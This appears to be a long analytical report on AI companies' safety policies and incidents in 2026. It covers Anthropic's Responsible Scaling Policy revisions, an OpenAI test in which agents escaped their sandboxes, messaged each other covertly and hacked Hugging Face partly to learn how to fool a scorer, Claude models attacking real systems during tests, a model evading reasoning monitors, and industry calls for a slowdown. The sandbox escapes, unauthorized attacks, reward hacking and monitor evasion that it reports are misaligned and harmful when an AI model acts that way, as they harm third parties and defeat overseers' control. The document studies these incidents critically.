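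### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards moved to the industry list, including security good enough to protect model weights from state-backed thieves, which had been part of ASL-4. Anthropic wrote of the measures on that list that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

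Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and added two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic grades its own progress toward these goals and does not treat them as binding.

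It also made three promises that depend on rivals. Two apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do or dramatically accelerate the work of large, elite research teams.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
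- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it will match their precautions, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first promise is what the strategic explanation predicts of a careful developer with a large lead. But it may never take effect. Karnofsky points out that companies know little about their competitors' safeguards or about models still in training, so "clear evidence" will be hard to find. The second promise does not apply if even one competitor at the frontier is careless.

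Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead.

### Anthropic's reasons

In the policy's introduction, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. This puts the "better us than them" argument into the company's own rules. Anthropic adds that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

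In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons: its tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and the requirements for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to meet. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which said that protecting model weights from the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

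### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, and began pushing for the change the following month. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds for weapons and AI research within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once they did. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing the company to a similar degree. As he describes it, Anthropic could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or improve its security gradually and hope it would not have to meet the requirements soon.

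If staff declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, Anthropic might have to stop while its rivals continued. So Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Karnofsky's testimony is valuable because it embarrasses his employer. But it also supports the change he wanted, and he is judging his own colleagues in saying they resisted. He blames the pressure on the policy, but the policy created that pressure only because Anthropic wanted to keep up with its competitors, so it was production pressure too. Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky replies that nobody has much experience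 with such reviews. Reviewers without conflicts of interest are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organizations and could become major donors to them.

Karnofsky says a company is in a "grey zone" when it can make neither a good case that risk is low nor a convincing case that risk is high. His main example is biological weapons. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that its newest models posed little danger, so it activated ASL-3. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish. Karnofsky expects AI companies to stay in this zone for a long time. He thinks a company that paused there would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money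 and hire people.

A pause is harder to defend in public when a model falls in the grey zone, but a promise to pause is also most useful then. If the model were obviously dangerous, governments and customers might stop the company anyway. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position when they could not prove that the joint would fail.

Karnofsky also denies that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does. He argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also exploit the other's restraint. To rule out the dilemma, he would have to show that some rivals prefer a race even to restraint by everyone, and he declines to name any companies.

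His view also differs from the company's official one, which treats the race as a collective action problem, much like a prisoner's dilemma with more players. Karnofsky writes that he does not think of the race as a coordination problem. Anthropic should try to negotiate an agreement if rivals would accept joint restraint, but if they would not, only governments could impose one. Karnofsky acknowledges that people at Anthropic tell different stories about what changed, and believes that both his own and the company's are honest.

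He does not rule out pausing alone, and has a private document on the circumstances that would call for it. But he has little confidence that anyone could turn those circumstances into a reliable rule in advance.

### Critics and GovAI's mixed verdict

The commenter who had talked to Anthropic's employees calls version 3.0 a meaningful breach of a promise, even though the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it. Before the change, the commenter had told employees that no company could protect its models from state-backed hackers and that Anthropic would probably rewrite the requirement before having to meet it. The commenter says nearly all of them dismissed the warning. If so, many staff believed in a commitment that the person in charge of rewriting it considered unworkable. Their belief resembles the good faith that Meyer and Rowan described.

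Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with bridge engineering applies even to the strict version of the promise. Anthropic never put a number on "acceptable levels", so it could have kept the promise while accepting far more danger than a bridge designer would.

Another objection, made in the forum essay *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, is that people who argue against pausing alone usually consider what happens when a less careful company takes the lead but ignore many other possible effects. Karnofsky concedes one of these, that a pause could credibly signal danger and lead to government action, but he thinks it would more likely backfire in the political climate of early 2026. He adds that a company leading a race is better placed to propose a draw than one that has dropped out.

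Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attacks Anthropic's wider strategy. Amodei admits that his "race to the top" works best when Anthropic leads, which also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate", so getting rivals to copy them does little to make up for a faster race. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can influence others without leading. This weakens the case against pausing, because a company that paused and fell to second place would keep some of its influence.

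Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny that an unfavorable Risk Report will not. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

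They reasoned that if Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little to the danger from everyone else's. This incentive remains in version 3.0, since Anthropic may still justify a risky model by comparing it with its rivals' models. When that comparison plays a major part in a decision, however, the Risk Report needs approval from both the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the directors.

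Williams and Freund also suggest unconditional promises that Anthropic could easily have made, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain capability. A need to keep up with rivals does not explain why Anthropic left these out.

### Revisions after February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it said that it might pause even when none of the conditions about rivals applied, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Later that month it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model now meets it only if it can replace one of the few leading specialists whose knowledge is the main obstacle to making such a weapon. But the weapon need only be able to cause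 harm comparable to COVID-19, whereas version 3.0 specified far greater damage. It is hard to say whether the new threshold is stricter overall.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed the most. In 2025, its lowest step was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the company promised to explain how it had made such a model acceptably safe. Version 3.0 dropped this step and kept only a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic changed the details in April and again on July 8. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably involve automated research. Steady progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress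 would be much slower without AI's help.

Anthropic says, plausibly, that the danger it has in mind, AI that rapidly improves itself, has proved difficult to define. But the definition also determines when outside review can become compulsory and when the company's two promises to delay can apply. Two months later, Amodei said that AI was speeding up its own development. This means that Anthropic was redefining the threshold while its models were getting closer to it, though it does not prove that the pace had doubled.

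The July version also reduced the number of employees who see complete Risk Reports. Version 3.0 had promised them to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version left out something important. Anthropic now promises complete reports to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to the rest, because the company has grown and some information is very sensitive. If a future Risk Report leaves out a serious danger, fewer people will be able to notice. The change is meant to prevent leaks, but it could lead to structural secrecy.

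### What the policy made Anthropic do

The safeguards of May 2025 are the best evidence that the RSP affected the company's conduct. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built filters, which it calls classifiers, against chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers had to run cheaply inside its products, and companies that sold access to Claude had to use them too. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something like the RSP, because the work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities.

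He is unsure the result was worth the effort. The commenter on his post thinks that about ten hours' work is enough to get around basically any model's defenses, but admits to spending only about five hours on the question.

The RSP also led Anthropic to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks the limit was probably worthwhile but may have drawn attention away from more ordinary security work. Anthropic also published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards. When staff later proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

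OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have done so in all. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on these policies. Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind added comparable clauses in 2025, so Anthropic's example may also have led other companies to loosen their commitments.

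The new version has also produced some results. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027, to build an internal method for defeating its own classifiers that would match everything outsiders found in its reward program. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on October 6 with an automated system.

The RSP did not force Anthropic to stop work in any of these cases. Karnofsky writes that the old policy was effective mostly because it was a public goal that the company's leaders supported, and he does not think it made people sacrifice everything else for safety. He wants as much risk reduction as possible "per unit of business pain". Anthropic met ASL-3 at what it called a reasonable cost and gave up the levels that might have made it lose its place at the frontier. The financial explanation predicts the same choice, so the choice alone cannot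 show whether the company was protecting its profits or its ability to do safety research.

### Learning or normalization

Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether changes to a company's safety policy follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest that its standards are slipping (normalization). The table lists each revision alongside both the new safety information and the competitive events.

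| Revision | Main changes | Safety information | Competition or politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Looser testing rules and wider escape clause; new AI research threshold | A year's experience of testing | Possibility of less careful rivals |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; no duty to define the next level's tests early | Dangerous capabilities did not fit neat levels | None stated |
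| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Analysis of likely threats | None stated, but ASL-3 took effect that month |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to pause removed; Risk Reports and Roadmap added | Tests of biological risk remained ambiguous | Rivals expected to continue; little regulation |
| 3.1–3.3, April–May 2026 | Thresholds redefined; more power for the Trust | Old definitions did not match the intended dangers | None stated |
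| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold redefined; fewer staff see full reports | Definition still unsatisfactory | Need for secrecy as the company grew |

By this test, most of the smaller revisions look like learning. The two revisions that weakened the promise most, 2.0 and 3.0, both involved rivals. But almost all the reasons in the table come from Anthropic, which would be unlikely to announce that its standards were slipping.

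The dates are also weaker evidence than they seem. Karnofsky had been pushing for version 3.0 for a year, so an event in February 2026 could have affected when it appeared but not why he wanted it. He says he was correcting design flaws, not responding to a rise in danger or a recent disappointment about regulation. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not happened, so it was acting on a forecast about competition rather than responding to a particular move by a rival. Barkett and colleagues' test does not cover that case.

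The direction of the changes may be more revealing, because a company that is learning should sometimes find that it needs stricter rules, even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic became stricter in 2024 and 2025, when it added thresholds, and in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 without proof of danger. Since February 2026 it has strengthened outside review and said that it might pause, but it has not restored any unconditional duty to pause.

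In version 3.0, Anthropic removed its promise in one step and explained why, which does not look much like normalization in Vaughan's sense. The earlier loosening of test schedules and the changes to the AI research threshold fit the concept better, because each was small and had a technical justification.

### Whether the change was decoupling

Anthropic changed its policy before a model crossed the line that would have required a pause. Keeping the promise on paper and ignoring it at that point would have been ordinary policy-practice decoupling. By Karnofsky's account, there was already a gap between policy and likely practice, because Anthropic was publicly committed to a pause that he thought neither it nor any other frontier company would carry out. Version 3.0 closed most of this gap by lowering the policy to match Anthropic's likely practice, whereas recoupling usually raises practice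 to match the policy.

The new policy was more honest, but Anthropic can publish every report and reach every goal on its Roadmap while the risk stays high, because it no longer promises to keep the risk low. Karnofsky acknowledges this, writing that voluntary policies cannot keep the risk low without regulation. His admission was candid, but it came before the old rule could put the company at any disadvantage. He says he acted then in part because he thought waiting until the last moment would send a worse signal to other companies.

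The strategic explanation accounts for more of version 3.0 than the others. It is the reason Anthropic gave, it fits the promises that depend on rivals, and Karnofsky had held a version of it since 2023. It does not explain why version 3.0 lacks unconditional promises that would be easy to keep, or why the company let people believe for more than two years that its old promise was firm. A reputation for being willing to stop was useful to Anthropic then, whether or not anyone meant to exploit it.

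### Pauses without a promise

Anthropic did pause some of its work later in 2026. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that their teams had to meet set security criteria before returning.

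Anthropic slowed down in response to safety information, as the learning explanation predicts. But the strategic explanation also predicts this slowdown, because Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, had announced its own pause in early August.

Later in the year, the company slowed down without an incident prompting it. On November 30 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, as reported by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according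 to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The delay counts against the simplest financial explanation, because Amodei announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company had also activated part of the RSP on the eve of the debut. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to look careful that month, since prominent critics had just publicly condemned it for racing towards self-improving AI.

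There is no public record of Anthropic pausing under its old promise, but the company stopped or delayed training twice within ten months of dropping that promise. Karnofsky wrote in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. He may still be right, because the first pause followed an alarming event and the second was Amodei's choice. The first pause is also consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that leaders only half-believe the danger.

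Outsiders cannot tell when the next such pause is due or whether the company has skipped it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He gives no threshold for stopping. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

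## The escape of AI agents from an OpenAI test, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot". An organization that finds a serious anomaly can explain it away and carry on, as NASA did when it reclassified O-ring erosion as expected behavior, or it can conclude that its standard was too low. OpenAI carried on after the first warnings in May and June, and raised its standard only after the break-in.

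### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. An agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most its models could do. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The internal model accounted for most of the activity.

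No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. They found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service meant for installing software, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the unsolved 198. By July 8 they had also reached the internet. Between July 10 and July 13 they used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and downloaded four private collections of its code. They also entered an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used somebody's account at a third company.

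OpenAI asked METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior. They counted 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they expected the scoring program to detect the cheating and wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents called the attack unethical in their written reasoning and took no part. Another had doubts but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO".

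Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to agents that were taking over part of its own research network. OpenAI and Hugging Face then compared stolen credentials. On July 20, about a week after the intrusion, OpenAI realized that its agents were probably the intruder, and it said so publicly the next day.

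### What OpenAI knew before July

According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the behavior began in the spring. On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task it could not finish without the internet, and tried unsuccessfully to get online through the software service. Four days later, another agent left the first note there, asking other agents for a missing file. On May 26, agents reached the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and going online without permission. The report does not describe the team's response.

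On June 27 a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the software service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to this decision, which OpenAI's shorter account leaves out of its timeline.

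The agents kept going until the service crashed on July 4. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, blocked the flaws they had found, and reported the vulnerability to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet by the next day.

OpenAI had set its own standard by designing sandboxes to keep these agents offline and apart. On June 27 its staff knew that agents were communicating across that boundary and let the test continue. This is the closest the published record comes to normalization of deviance, but it was one decision by on-call staff, not a gradual process like NASA's acceptance of O-ring damage over years of flights. Nothing OpenAI has published shows staff citing the uneventful weeks since May as a reason to continue.

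After the July crash, OpenAI's responders found and fixed flaws in a piece of software and restarted the tests, apparently without asking why the models were trying so hard to get out. A closer parallel is NASA, where engineers kept finding a local cause for damage to the shuttle's O-rings and then approved the next flight. OpenAI later wrote that the broader implications for containment and alignment "were not yet understood".

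Structural secrecy explains more. A team saw the message board in late May, and responders identified it again on June 27. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. There is no sign that anyone hid it from them. OpenAI's explanation is that misbehavior by agents did not fit neatly into its categories for safety or security incidents. The company now wants to define which teams must respond and who can stop a test.

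Normalization may have happened at a more general level. AI developers have long known about reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training by a route its developers did not intend. OpenAI calls it a common problem and says it has patched the vast majority of cases it has seen. When it reviewed the internal model's training, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more frequent. Some of them had earned rewards, which taught the model to make more. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies investigate strange behavior systematically, so that it does not get absorbed into "an existing risk category". Reward hacking was such a category, but OpenAI had not simply accepted it. The company had studied the problem for a decade and was still trying to reduce it.

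OpenAI had also handled another anomaly more cautiously, changing its standards without a disaster to prompt it. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company admitted its part in the break-in, describes a model for long tasks that took unwanted actions during limited use by staff. OpenAI paused access to the model, then wrote new tests and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

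But OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the largest training runs, where it thought the risk was highest. The system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct did not cover the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using what it learned about the agents' actions.

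### What OpenAI stopped

Responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert on July 19. The next day OpenAI blocked the test across the company and temporarily cut off all outgoing network access from its research sandboxes. By July 23 it had locked away the weights of the internal model and closely related models, and on July 25 it stopped all remaining training and use of the internal model and its derivatives.

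The two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, on OpenAI's newest models intended for release. The largest planned run did not restart until August 28, more than five weeks after the discovery, partly because of the separate concern about Astra. Smaller runs restarted earlier, and product work continued throughout.

OpenAI reviewed the affected work item by item before letting it resume. Work that runs code written by a model now needs stronger isolation from other systems. OpenAI also requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the monitors raise their most serious alert, they page staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If staff cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

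The 30-minute rule is the best evidence that the standard changed. In June, on-call staff could let a test run because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule, being unsure is a reason to stop. The rule still depends on people following it at night and under pressure to finish a training run. In August, OpenAI was only beginning to build a system that would shut down work automatically.

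OpenAI has been less clear about how dangerous the internal model was. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, reported that safety experts took the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents had shown they could "successfully attack hardened production environments". That sounds much like the definition, yet OpenAI called Astra the first model it had placed at the Critical level. OpenAI could answer that hundreds of agents working together achieved what no single agent could. Labeling the internal model Critical after July would have made little difference, since OpenAI had already locked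 it away, but doing so earlier would have required stronger safeguards during development.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, starting on July 23. Anthropic found the first suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published a week later, reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations in six of 141,006 test runs. The earliest cases dated from April.

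Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Through a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, they were in fact online. The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, but it did not stop.
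- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Nobody at Anthropic noticed any of this for up to three months, and the first two victims it managed to contact had not noticed either. This was a failure to look, not normalization, because people cannot come to accept an anomaly they have not seen. Anthropic reacted within a day of seeing it.

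Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test setup and not in the models' behavior. This is reasonable for the start of each run, when the models had been misinformed, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that its target was real. The classification matters because a company can correct a faulty setup by closing an internet connection, while a fault in the model calls for different training. Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 had fallen short and promised more training on that behavior. It also noted that only its newest model had stopped by itself, but warned against concluding much from three cases.

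### Whether the new standard will last

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, about six weeks after it disclosed the break-in. If the cause was still unresolved, a quick return to the old pace would suggest that OpenAI had come to accept the anomaly as normal. OpenAI has some evidence that it had fixed part of the cause. It tested whether models working on the hardest ExploitGym tasks would attack tempting targets placed around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, according to OpenAI. But OpenAI built this test around an incident it already understood, and it acknowledges that future incidents may look different.

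The new monitoring works less well on Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating, and when researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI therefore released a model that weakens one of the main protections it had introduced after July. It disclosed this openly and added an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. One such release does not establish a pattern, but if later models become even harder to monitor and OpenAI keeps releasing them because nothing has gone wrong, that would be normalization in Vaughan's sense.

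Outsiders know least about the weeks most relevant to this question, because OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to the events of July 7 to 13. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. Three researchers spent a total of six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had access to the agents' unedited reasoning, and they say their report discloses any removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. But they were studying how the agents behaved, and OpenAI remains the only source on its staff's decisions.

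METR has since asked for independent experts to be allowed to investigate the root causes of serious incidents by running the models and studying their training data. It had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers escaping tests, faking results or acting against users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. With so many cases, companies will be tempted to treat each new one as routine. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

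OpenAI also had reasons besides safety to respond firmly. Fortune (2026) pointed out that hacking another company is a felony when a person does it, and that how OpenAI handled the affair could affect its share price when it went public. OpenAI also could not easily have kept quiet, because the address of one of its servers had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 24 other AI executives were demanding details, and that OpenAI promised a technical report that its board's safety committee would oversee.

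These pressures explain the apology and the prompt disclosure better than they explain some of what followed. The public would probably never have learned of the June 27 decision if OpenAI had not disclosed it, and much of the new monitoring covers research that customers do not see. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman, who later joined the calls for a joint slowdown, described the incident as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of half-belief.

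Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign and argued that a company should take "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long the delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quoted her, said there was no assurance that companies would do so. It also reported that OpenAI's heads of ethics and of safety systems had recently left, along with two others who had held senior safety or alignment posts. The article does not link their departures to the incident, but OpenAI had lost experienced people just as it was writing stricter rules.

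Soon after the break-in, the blogger Linch warned AI researchers in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that normalization of deviance would set in unless they drew red lines in advance. In its August report, OpenAI said it plans to draw some by setting thresholds for when misbehavior in training requires immediate containment, when the company can correct it during the run, and when a correction can wait until the next run. The report does not include the thresholds, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI later moved a kind of misbehavior from the first group to the last.

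## The calls for a joint slowdown, July to December 2026

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help prepare ways to slow AI development. By mid-September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had all endorsed a slower pace. These months are the closest thing yet to a test of the strategic explanation. If leaders keep scaling only because a pause by one company would help its less careful rivals, they should take a real chance to slow down together.

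### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

Anthropic was the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development, which it did on June 4, according to Axios. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In January Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", so his company's position had changed considerably in five months. But Anthropic wanted the option to pause and did not propose starting a pause.

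The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", was equally cautious. Its full text appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog. The signers wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said society might need "the option to buy time", but each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,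 OpenAI, and Meta*).

Amodei signed the petition, along with several of Anthropic's co-founders. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. xAI was notably absent. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signers. Of these, 267 were anonymous, perhaps because some employees thought it risky to ask for restraint publicly even when their bosses had signed.

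An early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, suggested that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the petition, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people signed at a higher rate, although the organizers seem to have concentrated on recruiting them. Many of the other employees may not have seen the petition or may avoid signing things, so the low overall percentages do not show that they disagreed.

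Soares called the petition decent by the standards of 2024 but "softpedaling". He objected to its opening claim that AI could create a much better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed". He said experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilization is 2–20% or more than 90%. thezvi agreed that the sentence was weak, but thought that leaving the danger vague allowed so many people to sign.

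The phrase "competitive pressure" is also vague, and its meaning differs under the rival explanations. Leo Gao, a signer from OpenAI, wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone and that companies had to coordinate "to survive". Another OpenAI signer, Jason Wolfe, wrote that competition rewards whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk. Gao's comment fits the strategic explanation, while Wolfe's could equally describe companies afraid of losing customers.

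Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, a company's call for a joint slowdown is poor evidence of its motives, because even a selfish company would prefer one to an all-out race. A company that would most like to keep racing while its rivals slow down will call for a joint slowdown and then cheat. A company that prefers a joint slowdown even to racing alone, because it fears what it is building, will hold back as long as it can see that the others are doing so. Both would have endorsed the petition, but the second would have less reason to resist inspection.

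### A resignation and two replies

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced that he was quitting the industry after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure the researchers worked under, though he did not claim it was fake.

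Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he argued that he had nothing to gain from making Anthropic look powerful. Giving up the shares was a sacrifice and is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though he still owns equity in OpenAI. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners in overseeing their models.

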